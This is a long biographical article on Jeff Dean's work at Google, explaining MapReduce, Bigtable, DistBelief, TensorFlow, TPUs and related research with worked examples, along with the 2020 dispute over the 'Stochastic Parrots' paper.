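# Jeff Dean's career at Google, from its early computing systems to chief scientist

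## From an undergraduate thesis to Google's computing systems, 1990 to 2010

Jeffrey Dean, born in Hawaii in 1968, is an American computer scientist who worked at Google for almost 27 years. With Sanjay Ghemawat he wrote much of the software that let thousands of cheap computers work on one job, and he later led the company's research on artificial intelligence. His posts there were:

- Mid-1999: engineer, working on the systems that collected and indexed web pages, answered queries and placed advertisements
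- 2011: co-founder of Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, and its leader from 2012
- April 2018: head of Google's AI research
- April 2023: chief scientist, and afterwards also a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models
- 5 August 2026: departure to found the company Discovery Loop with Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026)

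### A thesis on neural networks

Dean came across neural networks in 1990, in part of a parallel computing course at the University of Minnesota, and proposed to write his undergraduate thesis on them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers learned from examples, instead of on rules a programmer writes. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on the examples, and a calculation called the gradient gives the direction and strength of each adjustment.

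The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single parameter, w. Suppose w starts at 2 and an example pairs the input 3 with the correct output 9. The network's output is 6. If the error is the squared difference, (3w − 9)², its gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so the error falls steeply as w rises. Training moves w a small step against the gradient. A step of, say, a hundredth of the gradient raises w to 2.18 and improves the output to 6.54. After many such steps, w settles close to 3. A real network needs a gradient for every parameter, and backpropagation, the method in the thesis's title, calculates them by working backwards from the output.

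Dean programmed two ways of sharing the work among processors. One, which he called pattern partitioning, is now usually called data parallelism. Each processor holds a copy of the whole network and takes different examples. If a second processor takes the input 1 with the correct output 3, its gradient is −2. The processors add −18 and −2, and both move w to 2.20. One processor working through both examples would reach the same value, because the gradient of a sum of errors is the sum of their gradients. The drawback is that the processors have to exchange a gradient for every parameter after each round. Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018) reports that this version gained speed as Dean enlarged the network and the input data.

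The other way, model parallelism, splits the network itself. Each processor holds some of the parameters, and the examples pass from one processor to the next. This allows a network to be too large for one machine, but a processor sits idle whenever the one before it has nothing ready to pass on.

Dean told the podcaster Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he ran both versions on a 32-processor machine and expected that many processors to be enough for "really awesome neural nets". In his essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), he says he had hoped 64 would be enough. Both numbers were far too low. He later estimated that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990 to make headway on hard problems, and computers did not reach that level until about 2008. Dean eventually went back to parallel training at Google, and in Yang's (2012) profile he called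 it "ironic" that he had returned to his thesis topic.

Dean earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in 1996 under Craig Chambers, with a dissertation on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. He then worked in a research lab at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, on processor design, information retrieval, and tools for measuring where programs spend their time.

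### Google's machines and their failures

Dean approached Google himself in 1999. He told Patel that the company had 25 or 26 people at the time. Ghemawat followed him in December. The two had begun writing programs together at Digital, where their laboratories were two blocks apart, and at Google they continued to share one computer, usually with Ghemawat at the keyboard and Dean in a chair beside him. Wilson Hsieh, a longtime colleague, thought Dean was great at wild new ideas and prototypes and credited Ghemawat with building things to last. Both eventually became Senior Fellows, the top rank on Google's engineering ladder, and in 2018 they were the only two. The rank marks technical standing, and Ghemawat held it without managing anyone.

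The first problem they had to solve was the index. When a user types a query, a search engine consults an index that lists the pages containing each word. The company has to rebuild this index as the web changes, and by 2000 no single computer could process Google's. The company built computers from ordinary parts and joined them in a cluster, a network of computers programmed to work on one job. It had about 1,500 of these machines, of which about 1,200 worked.

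In March 2000 the index that users searched was five months old, because the programs that rebuilt it had stopped working the previous October. Google was negotiating to supply searches to Yahoo at the time and had promised an index ten times larger. After days of looking for a mistake in the code, Dean and Ghemawat examined the index as raw binary digits and found ones where there should have been zeros. Memory chips had corrupted the data. Google's computers lacked the hardware that let more expensive machines tolerate such errors. The two wrote code to compensate for the bad machines, and later added checkpoints to the program that collected web pages, so that a fault no longer forced it to start over.

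### MapReduce

Those repairs dealt with one program at a time. While rewriting the collecting and indexing programs for the third time, Dean and Ghemawat noticed that they kept solving the same problem: how to divide a job among unreliable machines and still get a correct answer. In February 2003 they wrote the first version of a library that did this for any job of a certain form. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, describe it. The programmer supplies two functions, map and reduce, whose names come from Lisp, an old programming language, and the library does the rest. Counting the words in two sentences, "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog ran", goes like this:

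1. Split. The library cuts the input into pieces, normally of 16 to 64 megabytes, and starts copies of the program on many machines. One copy, the master, hands out tasks, and the others, the workers, carry them out. Here each sentence is a piece and goes to its own worker.
2. Map. Each worker applies the map function to its piece and gets pairs of a key and a value. In a word count the key is a word and the value is 1. The first sentence yields (the, 1), (cat, 1), (saw, 1), (the, 1), (dog, 1), and the second yields (the, 1), (dog, 1), (ran, 1). The workers keep these pairs on their own disks.
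3. Group by key. A fixed rule assigns each key to one reduce task, so all the pairs for "the" meet in one place, whichever machine produced them. The workers on the reduce side fetch their pairs over the network and sort them: cat [1], dog [1, 1], ran [1], saw [1], the [1, 1, 1].
4. Reduce. The reduce function adds up each list and gives cat 1, dog 2, ran 1, saw 1, the 3. The results go into Google's shared file system, which keeps copies of every file on several machines.
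5. Rerun failed tasks. The master checks regularly that each worker responds. Suppose the second worker dies after finishing its map task. Its pairs were on its own disk, so the master gives "the dog ran" to another machine, which produces the same three pairs. A finished reduce task needs no rerun, because its output is already in the shared file system.
6. Start backup copies. Near the end of a job the master gives the tasks still running to a second machine as well, and takes whichever copy finishes first.

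The last step, running backup copies of tasks, deals with machines that still work but are slow. Dean and Ghemawat mention disks whose reading speed had dropped from 30 megabytes a second to 1, and a software bug that slowed computations on some machines more than a hundredfold. A job finishes only when its last task does, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. The backup copies typically use at most a few percent more computing.

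Running a task twice does no harm if the functions always give the same output for the same input, because the master ignores the second report of a finished map task. The output then matches what a single machine would produce if it ran the whole job without a fault. If a function involves chance, the guarantee is weaker, and two parts of the output may reflect different runs of the same map task.

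In a performance test, Dean and Ghemawat sorted ten billion 100-byte records, about one terabyte, on a cluster of about 1,800 machines. The programmer had to write fewer than 50 lines of code for the sort.

| Run of the sorting program | Time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 891 seconds | – |
| Backup tasks off | 1,283 seconds | 44% |
| 200 of 1,746 workers killed | 933 seconds | 5% |

With backup tasks off, all but five of the reduce tasks had finished after 960 seconds, and the job then waited about 300 more seconds for those five. Slow machines therefore delayed the job far more than dead ones did. But the test somewhat understates the delay from dead machines, because Dean and Ghemawat killed only the worker programs. The machines stayed healthy, and new workers started on them at once. They also ran the tests on a weekend afternoon, when the cluster was mostly idle, and report only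 one run of each kind. An accident provides better evidence that the system could handle failures. Network maintenance once cut off groups of 80 machines at a time for several minutes, and the job that was running still finished.

In August 2004 Google ran 29,423 MapReduce jobs. The average job used 157 machines and had 1.2 worker failures. By then the company had rebuilt its web index using MapReduce, with five to ten jobs run in sequence over more than 20 terabytes of documents. One stage of the indexing code shrank from about 3,800 lines to about 700, and a change that had taken a few months in the old system took a few days in the new one. Google later ran an average of 100,000 MapReduce jobs a day on more than 20 petabytes (20,000 terabytes) of data, according to the abstract of a 2008 version of the MapReduce article, which appears in High Scalability's *Paper*.

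### Bigtable

MapReduce processes a whole collection of data in one pass. Many Google products also needed to store enormous tables in which a program could quickly read or change one entry. *Bigtable* (Chang, Dean and colleagues, 2006) describes the system Google built for this, which took about seven person-years to design and write and had been in production use since April 2005. The paper has nine authors: Fay Chang, Dean, Ghemawat, Wilson Hsieh, Deborah Wallach, Mike Burrows, Tushar Chandra, Andrew Fikes and Robert Gruber.

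A Bigtable is a map from three things to one:

(row, column, timestamp) → value

The row and column are strings of text, the timestamp is a whole number, and the value is a string of bytes that Bigtable stores without interpreting. The paper's main example is a table of web pages. The row is the page's address with the parts of the site's name reversed, so that maps.google.com/index.html becomes com.google.maps/index.html. One column holds the contents of the page, and others hold the text of links that point to it. The timestamp records when Google fetched the page, so the table can hold several versions of it.

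Because Bigtable keeps its rows in alphabetical order, the reversal puts pages from one site next to each other, and a program that analyses the site can read them from a few machines. Grouping the pages also helps them compress well, since pages from one site repeat the same boilerplate. In one experiment the contents shrank to a tenth of their size, whereas the common compression program Gzip typically reduces web pages to a third or a quarter.

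A table starts as one block of rows, called a tablet. As it grows, Bigtable splits it into more tablets, each of about 100 to 200 megabytes and each covering a continuous range of rows. One server at a time looks after a given tablet, and a server typically has between ten and a thousand of them. To read a row, a program must first find out which server has the right tablet, and it does so in three steps:

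1. It reads a small file in Chubby, Google's service for locks and small shared files, which gives the location of the root tablet.
2. The root tablet gives the location of the right tablet in a special table called METADATA.
3. That METADATA tablet gives the location of the tablet that holds the row.

Three levels are enough for any table Google could have wanted. An entry in METADATA takes about one kilobyte, so a tablet of 128 megabytes holds 2¹⁷ entries, about 131,000. The root tablet can therefore point to 2¹⁷ METADATA tablets, and each of those to 2¹⁷ ordinary ones, which makes 2³⁴ tablets, or 2⁶¹ bytes of data. Programs cache the locations they have looked up, so they can usually contact the server directly. The server then combines the recent changes in its memory with the older data in files on the shared file system. If it fails, another server loads the same files and rebuilds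 the recent changes from a log.

Bigtable guaranteed that a change to one row would happen completely or not at all, but unlike ordinary databases, it made no such guarantee for a change across several rows. Chang and colleagues had planned to add one, put it off because nobody needed it yet, and later found that most applications could do without it. Bigtable's throughput also grew more slowly than the number of servers. With 500 times as many servers, it handled about 300 times as many random reads from memory but only about 100 times as many from disk, because each disk read moved 64 kilobytes over the network to deliver one kilobyte. Even so, by August 2006 more than sixty Google products and projects used Bigtable, on about 24,500 servers.

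### Translation, imitation and replacement

In 2007 Dean applied the same habits to machine translation. A Google team under Franz Och had won a government translation contest with a program that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. Its language model was a table of how often each sequence of words occurs on the web, not a neural network. For every word it translated, the program looked up about 100,000 of these counts on disk, which took some 17 minutes at roughly ten milliseconds each. Dean told Patel that he spent two or three months building a compressed table of five-word sequences, drawn from two trillion words of text. The new table fitted into the memory of 200 machines and answered many look-ups at once, which cut the time to translate a sentence to about a tenth of a second.

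Google kept its code private but published its designs, and outsiders rebuilt them. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were struggling to expand a small search engine called Nutch, wrote a free version of MapReduce that became Hadoop. Half of the fifty largest American companies came to use it, as did Facebook, LinkedIn, Netflix and the National Security Agency. Bigtable was the model for HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, and Cassandra, which began at Facebook, borrowed Bigtable's way of arranging data. Chang and colleagues' paper on Bigtable won a best-paper award at the conference where they presented it. Ten years later it entered the hall of fame of the Association for Computing Machinery's operating systems group, an honour for the most influential papers of the previous decade, as Kestelyn and Brukman, both of Google, reported in *Bigtable paper earns the SIGOPS 2016 Hall of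 Fame Award* (2016).

In 2010 Google stopped using MapReduce for web indexing, its most important use at the company. MapReduce rebuilt the index in sweeps, so a new page had to wait for the next sweep. Google replaced it with Percolator, which updates the index as each page comes in. Percolator runs on top of Bigtable and adds the guarantees across several rows that Bigtable lacked. For other work, engineers turned to Flume, which lets them write a long chain of steps as one program. Craig Chambers, Dean's former doctoral supervisor, led its design. In 2014 Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's infrastructure, said that the company hardly used MapReduce any more.

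MapReduce was not suited to training neural networks. Training takes many short rounds, each starting from the parameters the last one produced, whereas a MapReduce job reads files, makes one pass and writes files. When Dean and his colleagues took up neural networks in 2011, they considered MapReduce but wrote a new system called DistBelief instead.

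## Google Brain and the machinery for training neural networks, 2011 to early 2018

Google Brain began in 2011 at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist consulting for Google, had recently helped set up a small neural network project there called Project Marvin. According to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), Dean ran into Ng in an office kitchen early that year, heard about the project and gave it his "20 percent" time, the working hours Google employees could spend outside their main job. Dean soon suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. In late spring Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, became the first intern. By then some engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

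Accounts differ on who founded the team. Some name only Ng and Corrado, and others add Dean, Le or both. Vanian's *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future* (2016) calls Dean a co-founder. The order of events supports counting Ng, Dean and Corrado as founders. Ng had the project running before Dean joined, the three did the early work part-time, and Le came a little later as Ng's student.

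Ng left in the team's second year and later ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who had worked on neural networks since the 1960s, arrived at about the same time, officially as an intern. Dean is usually said to have become leader in 2012, a date based on Ng's departure because the change seems to have been informal. Metis Strategy's *Jeff Dean, Head of Google Brain* (2016) gives him that title, but at the end of the same year The New York Times called him the "de facto head" and gave his formal title as Senior Fellow. Y Combinator (2017), a start-up investor, introduced him as the project's leader that August.

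### DistBelief

The team wanted to train networks too large for one computer. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images, were already speeding up neural-network arithmetic, but they typically had less than six gigabytes of memory and helped little when a network did not fit. Google had plenty of ordinary machines, so the team wrote DistBelief, which could spread the training of one network over thousands of them. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, a 2012 paper by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, described how it worked.

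DistBelief combines the two methods from Dean's undergraduate thesis, with model parallelism inside each copy of the network and data parallelism between the copies. The copies share their progress through a parameter server, a group of machines that holds the current value of every parameter. Other researchers had used parameter servers to sort documents by topic, and DistBelief applied the idea to deep networks. Each copy repeats four steps:

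1. Fetch the current parameters from the server.
2. Calculate the gradient on a small batch of examples.
3. Send the gradient to the server, which adjusts the parameters.
4. Start again at once, without waiting for the other copies.

Because the copies don't wait for one another, a copy often works from parameters that have since changed. In the network with one parameter, w, whose correct value is 3, suppose the server holds w = 2 and moves w by a twentieth of each gradient. Copies A and B both fetch that value. Copy A, which finishes first, has an example with input 3 and correct output 9. Copy B has one with input 2 and correct output 6.

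| Update | Value of w behind the gradient | Gradient | New w on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's update | 2 | −18 | 2.90 |
| B's update, as it happens | 2 (out of date) | −8 | 3.30 |
| B's update, if B had fetched w again | 2.90 | −0.8 | 2.94 |

B's gradient was right for w = 2, but by the time it arrived, w was already close to the correct value of 3, and the update pushed w past it. Training can recover. If A now fetches 3.30 and uses the same example again, its gradient is 5.4 and w falls to 3.03.

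Dean and colleagues accepted such errors because the alternative was to let the slowest machine hold up all the others, the problem that backup tasks had addressed in MapReduce. They conceded that there was little theory to show that the method was safe for deep networks, but it worked well in practice. Two precautions helped. They began training with a single copy and added the rest later, and they used Adagrad, a method that gives each parameter its own step size:

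step size = γ / √(sum of the squares of all the parameter's gradients so far)

Here γ is a constant. After gradients of −18 and −8, the step size is γ/√388, or about γ/20, so a parameter that has already had large gradients is adjusted in smaller steps.

Larger networks gained more from being split across machines. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one, and slowed down beyond that because of the traffic between machines. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. The cluster also trained many copies of the speech network in parallel, and reached the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. This compared a large cluster with a single GPU, so it doesn't show which was more economical.

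### The cat experiment

The team's best-known use of DistBelief tested whether a network could learn to recognise things without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and six colleagues (2011), including Dean, Corrado and Ng, trained a nine-layer network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The team used five copies of the network, each spread over 169 machines.

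The images had no labels to compare the network's output with, so the network had to compress each image into a set of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Training reduced the difference between the original and rebuilt images. A penalty kept most of the numbers small, which tends to make individual units respond to particular patterns. A unit is a part of the network that turns several input numbers into one output number.

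After training, Le and colleagues looked for a unit that responded to cats. They ran 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures through the network and checked how well each unit's output separated the two groups. The best unit classified about 75% of the pictures correctly. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best unit in the network before training scored 66%. A unit for human faces scored 81.7%, but accuracy fell to 72.5% when they removed images with detectable faces from the training data.

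The network had learned something about cats from unlabelled images, but it was a weak cat detector. Nothing in its training linked the pattern to the word "cat", and the researchers needed labelled pictures to find the unit that responded to cats.

They then used the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to train the network further to sort the images. It scored 15.8%, an often-quoted result that was 70% better than the previous best.

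| Percentage of images classified correctly | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Le and colleagues' network, labelled images only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| The same network, trained first without labels | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Learning from unlabelled images helped in both tests. But in the test with 22,000 categories, it accounted for only 2.2 of the 6.5 points gained, and the large network would have beaten the earlier record without it. The comparison with earlier work is also approximate, because the researchers split the images between training and testing differently.

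A few months after Hinton arrived at Google, he and two students made large gains in an ImageNet contest with a network trained in six days on two GPUs. Google hired all three in 2013. Their success suggested that good image recognition did not require 16,000 ordinary cores and could be achieved more cheaply. DistBelief could not spread training over many GPUs, which the blog post *Google DistBelief paper* (2017) singles out as a sign of its age.

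In speech recognition, the team replaced part of Google's existing system with a neural network and got the biggest improvement in about 20 years. The New York Times attributes these early successes mainly to computers and staff, since many of the underlying ideas were decades old.

### TensorFlow

DistBelief was also hard to change. A researcher who wanted to try a new training method had to modify the parameter server, a complicated C++ program, but most researchers preferred simpler languages such as Python. Dean and Ghemawat were among the 22 people who wrote *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), which describes DistBelief's replacement. Google's engineers give another reason for the change in a white paper also called *TensorFlow* (2016): maintaining separate systems for training large networks and running small ones had become a burden.

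In TensorFlow, a programmer describes a calculation as a dataflow graph. Each point in the graph is an operation, and the lines between points carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers. For the network with one parameter, the graph would contain:

- a variable that stores w, now 2
- a multiplication that takes w and the input 3 and gives 6
- a subtraction that takes away the correct output 9 and gives −3
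- a squaring operation that gives the error, 9
- operations that calculate the gradient, −18, and change the stored w

The parameters and the rules for updating them are thus ordinary parts of the graph, and a researcher can change the training method without editing TensorFlow's own code. The graph also shows which operations depend on which, so TensorFlow can run independent ones at the same time and send each to a suitable chip. The same program could train a network on a cluster of GPUs and later run it on a phone.

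Abadi and colleagues also got good results when the copies of a network waited for one another. Many researchers had believed that large-scale training required the copies to run without waiting, as they did in DistBelief.

Google released TensorFlow as open-source software in November 2015, which it had not done with MapReduce or Bigtable. More than 60 teams inside Google used TensorFlow in about its first year. Dean wrote in his essay on the decade that people had downloaded it more than 50 million times by 2021.

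TensorFlow soon had rivals. PyTorch, released in 2016, became popular with researchers because it made new ideas easy to express in Python. In 2018 Google released JAX, a Python library that shares a compiler with TensorFlow, and later used it to train the first Gemini models. TensorFlow remains in use, but it no longer has the central place in research that it had in its first years.

### The Tensor Processing Unit

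As speech recognition improved, it could have become expensive to run. In 2013 someone at Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks doing the recognition, the company would have to double its data centres. Dean usually gets credit for this estimate. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe it in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* without naming who made it, though Dean is one of the paper's more than seventy authors.

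Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but had always decided against them, because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare machines. The 2013 estimate led Google to start building a chip, with the goal of ten times the performance of a GPU for the same cost. It had the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) running in its data centres 15 months later. The first TPU only ran networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs for training.

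The TPU is fast because it does little besides multiply and add. A trained network usually tolerates rounding, so the chip can work with whole numbers of eight binary digits, which need much smaller circuits than the numbers common in training. It has a grid of 256 by 256 units, 65,536 in all, and each can do one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

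The parameters stay in the grid while the inputs move through it from unit to unit. This saves energy, because reading from memory uses more than the arithmetic does.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the chip on six networks of the kinds that made up 95% of this work in Google's data centres. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU of the same period, and its operations per watt were 30 to 80 times higher. The GPU could not work at full capacity because the networks had to answer users quickly. The comparison also left out some newer GPUs, which lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required. The gains therefore apply to Google's workload in 2015, not to GPUs in general. The TPU also often ran well below its maximum speed, because four of the six networks had to wait for parameters to arrive from memory. Later versions of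 the TPU could train networks too.

### Distillation

Another way to reduce the computation needed to run a network is to make the network smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to imitate either a large network or the averaged answers of several. Rich Caruana and colleagues had already shown that this was possible, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed a more general version.

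The method uses the large network's wrong answers as well as its right one. A network that classifies pictures gives every category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a photograph of a BMW, "garbage truck" might get a tiny probability, but one still far higher than "carrot", and this tells the small network which things look alike. Ordinary labels contain no such information. To make these differences large enough to learn from, distillation divides the scores by a number T, the temperature:

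probability of category i = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all categories

Here zᵢ is the score of category i. Suppose the scores are 10, 4 and 0:

| Category | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.7% | 70% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9% |

The small network learns to match the probabilities in the last column, using the same T, and switches to T = 1 after training. It usually also learns from the correct labels, which get less weight.

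In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally and 74 when trained by distillation. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they adjusted one parameter to make the answer "3" more likely, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had been trained without any.

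They also tried the method on a slightly outdated version of the speech network in Android's voice search. Averaging ten networks raised the share of short sound segments identified correctly from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled network reached 60.8%. The word error rate fell only from 10.9% to 10.7% with either the ten networks or the distilled one. Distillation thus kept nearly all of the benefit with about a tenth of the computation, but the benefit to users was small in this case.

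### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts makes a network larger without making it equally more expensive to run. The idea dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, with Le, Hinton and Dean among the seven authors, made it work at a far larger scale. They inserted a layer with up to thousands of small networks, the experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each word. The output is a weighted sum:

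y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gating network gives it. Suppose there are four experts with gating scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and the network keeps the top two. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the others get zero. If the chosen experts' outputs are 10 and 20, the layer's output is about 12.7. The computer doesn't run the other two experts, so having more experts adds little computation.

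This created two difficulties. First, each expert saw too few examples at a time for the hardware to work efficiently. If the gate picks 4 of 4,096 experts for each of 1,024 words, an expert gets one word on average. Shazeer and colleagues therefore gave each machine its own copy of the ordinary layers but kept only one copy of each expert, which received words from all the machines. This again combined data and model parallelism.

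The other difficulty was that the gating network tended to keep choosing the same few experts, which then trained faster and became even more likely to be chosen. In one test, the busiest expert had almost 18 times the average load. Adding a penalty for uneven use brought this down to 1.14 times and improved the predictions.

The researchers judged their language models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. With 4,096 experts, perplexity was 24% lower than in models that used the same amount of computation per word. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, 65,536 experts lowered it by 39%. The largest model, with 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, did worse than that, possibly because it used each expert too rarely. In a test of English-to-French translation, a mixture of experts beat Google's existing system while doing less than half as much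 computation per word.

### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most later language models. Its eight authors were Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. Dean was not one of them, although some accounts list him as an author. Uszkoreit proposed the central idea, Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer devised important parts of the mechanism. The confusion may arise because Vaswani, Shazeer, Kaiser and Gomez worked at Google Brain while Dean led it, and because he and Shazeer had published the mixture-of-experts paper five months earlier.

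Most language networks of the time processed a sentence one word after another, so they couldn't start on a word until they had finished the one before. The transformer relates every word directly to all the others through a calculation called attention, which lets a computer process all the words of a training sentence at once. On the English-to-French test, Vaswani and colleagues' transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, against 40.56 for Dean and Shazeer's recent mixture of experts. The transformer also used about a fifth as much computation for training.

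## Head of Google's AI research, 2018 to April 2023

Google merged its search and AI divisions in February 2016 and put John Giannandrea in charge of both. On 2 April 2018 it split them again, according to BusinessTech's *Google announces management shake up* (2018). Ben Gomes took over search and Dean took over AI. Giannandrea was supposed to stay at Google in another role, but within two days Meyer reported that he was leaving to run Apple's AI strategy (*Apple Just Poached Google’s AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*, 2018).

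Dean continued to lead Google Brain while running the new AI division (Engadget, 2018). Stanford HAI's *Jeff Dean* describes him as overseeing Google's research and health divisions. He did not oversee DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, which its parent company Alphabet ran as a separate company. Alphabet therefore had two large AI laboratories under different heads until April 2023, when it merged them and Dean moved out of management (Fortune, 2023).

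### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In October 2019 Dean and two search executives told reporters about BERT, a transformer-based language model that Google had begun using to interpret search queries. When a reporter asked whether BERT would pick up sexist language from its training text, Dean said Google checked for this in all its machine-learning products. He cited the work of people like Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google Brain's Ethical AI team of about a dozen researchers.

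A year later Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on the risks of such models with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and a student of Bender's. It surveyed earlier research and contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) lists four risks in the draft:

- Training large models uses a lot of electricity and money, which favours rich organisations.
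- The training text contains abusive language, and there is too much of it for anyone to check.
- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from models that might understand language or need less data.
- Fluent text can fool people into believing false information.

Gebru told Dean about the paper in October 2020. He replied that it was not his area of expertise but that he would learn from reading it. The dispute then went as follows, mostly according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*:

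- 7 October 2020: The researchers submitted the paper for internal review. Google approved it the next day, according to Vice, and they sent it to a conference.
- Late November: Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Dean's division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google researchers' names by 27 November.
- 26 November: Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of the paper's supposed faults. Kacholia had told him not to give her a copy.
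- 1 December: Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging them to stop writing diversity documents.
- 2 December: Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once.
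- 3 December: Dean gave staff his account by email.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints Dean's message. He complained that the researchers had given one day's notice of their deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers' comments. He also said the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. He took joint responsibility with Kacholia for the refusal, calling it a decision that "Megan and I ultimately made", but Simonite could not establish who had first wanted to stop the paper.

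Neither complaint fully explains the refusal. Google had approved the paper before the researchers submitted it, and colleagues published data on review times to dispute that the two-week rule was normal practice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft had 128 references, including some on efficiency and on measuring bias, and Bender said she was open to adding more. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

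Dean wrote that Google accepted Gebru's "decision to resign", whereas Gebru said Google had fired her. She had offered to resign at a later date only if Google refused her conditions, but Google chose the date. Kacholia's email criticised Gebru's message to the mailing list as unfit for a manager, and Bengio did not know of any resignation. These facts fit a dismissal better, although Gebru's offer allowed Google to call it a resignation.

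By 4 December, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter calling on Dean and Kacholia to explain how they had rejected the paper. The Ethical AI team then asked for Gebru's reinstatement. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that the team also asked for Kacholia's removal from its line of management.

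Mitchell used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, the company accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

On the same day Dean told staff that he was sorry Google had not handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity". He did not apologise to her directly, as Gadgets 360 pointed out. Google announced several changes:

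- Executives' performance reviews would depend partly on diversity goals.
- The number of human resources staff working on keeping employees would double.
- Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, would lead a single organisation for responsible AI, including Gebru and Mitchell's old team.
- A more unified process for approving papers would make clear who was responsible at each step.

A Google source told Simonite that under the new process, papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google had already introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020, and Mitchell feared it could lead to censorship (Gadgets 360, 2021).

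The paper came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the other three Google researchers were not listed, though Bender (2021) named them in a later talk. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* described the published paper as so uncontroversial that it was hard to see why Google had objected, and cautioned that Simonite seemed to have relied mainly on Gebru and Mitchell's side.

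### The argument over energy

Dean's complaint about energy can be checked against figures he helped publish in April 2021. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, David Patterson, Dean and colleagues calculated the electricity used in training like this:

energy = hours × number of chips × average power per chip × data-centre overhead

Suppose 1,000 chips draw 300 watts each for 240 hours, and cooling and other overheads add 10%. Training then uses 79,200 kilowatt-hours. This emits about 32 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the local grid emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but only about 6 tonnes if it emits 0.08 kilograms.

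The "Stochastic Parrots" draft cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one automated search for a better network design would have emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Patterson and colleagues put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, nearly 90 times lower. Strubell and colleagues had assumed average data centres, older chips and a search run on full-size networks, but Google had used much smaller networks for the search.

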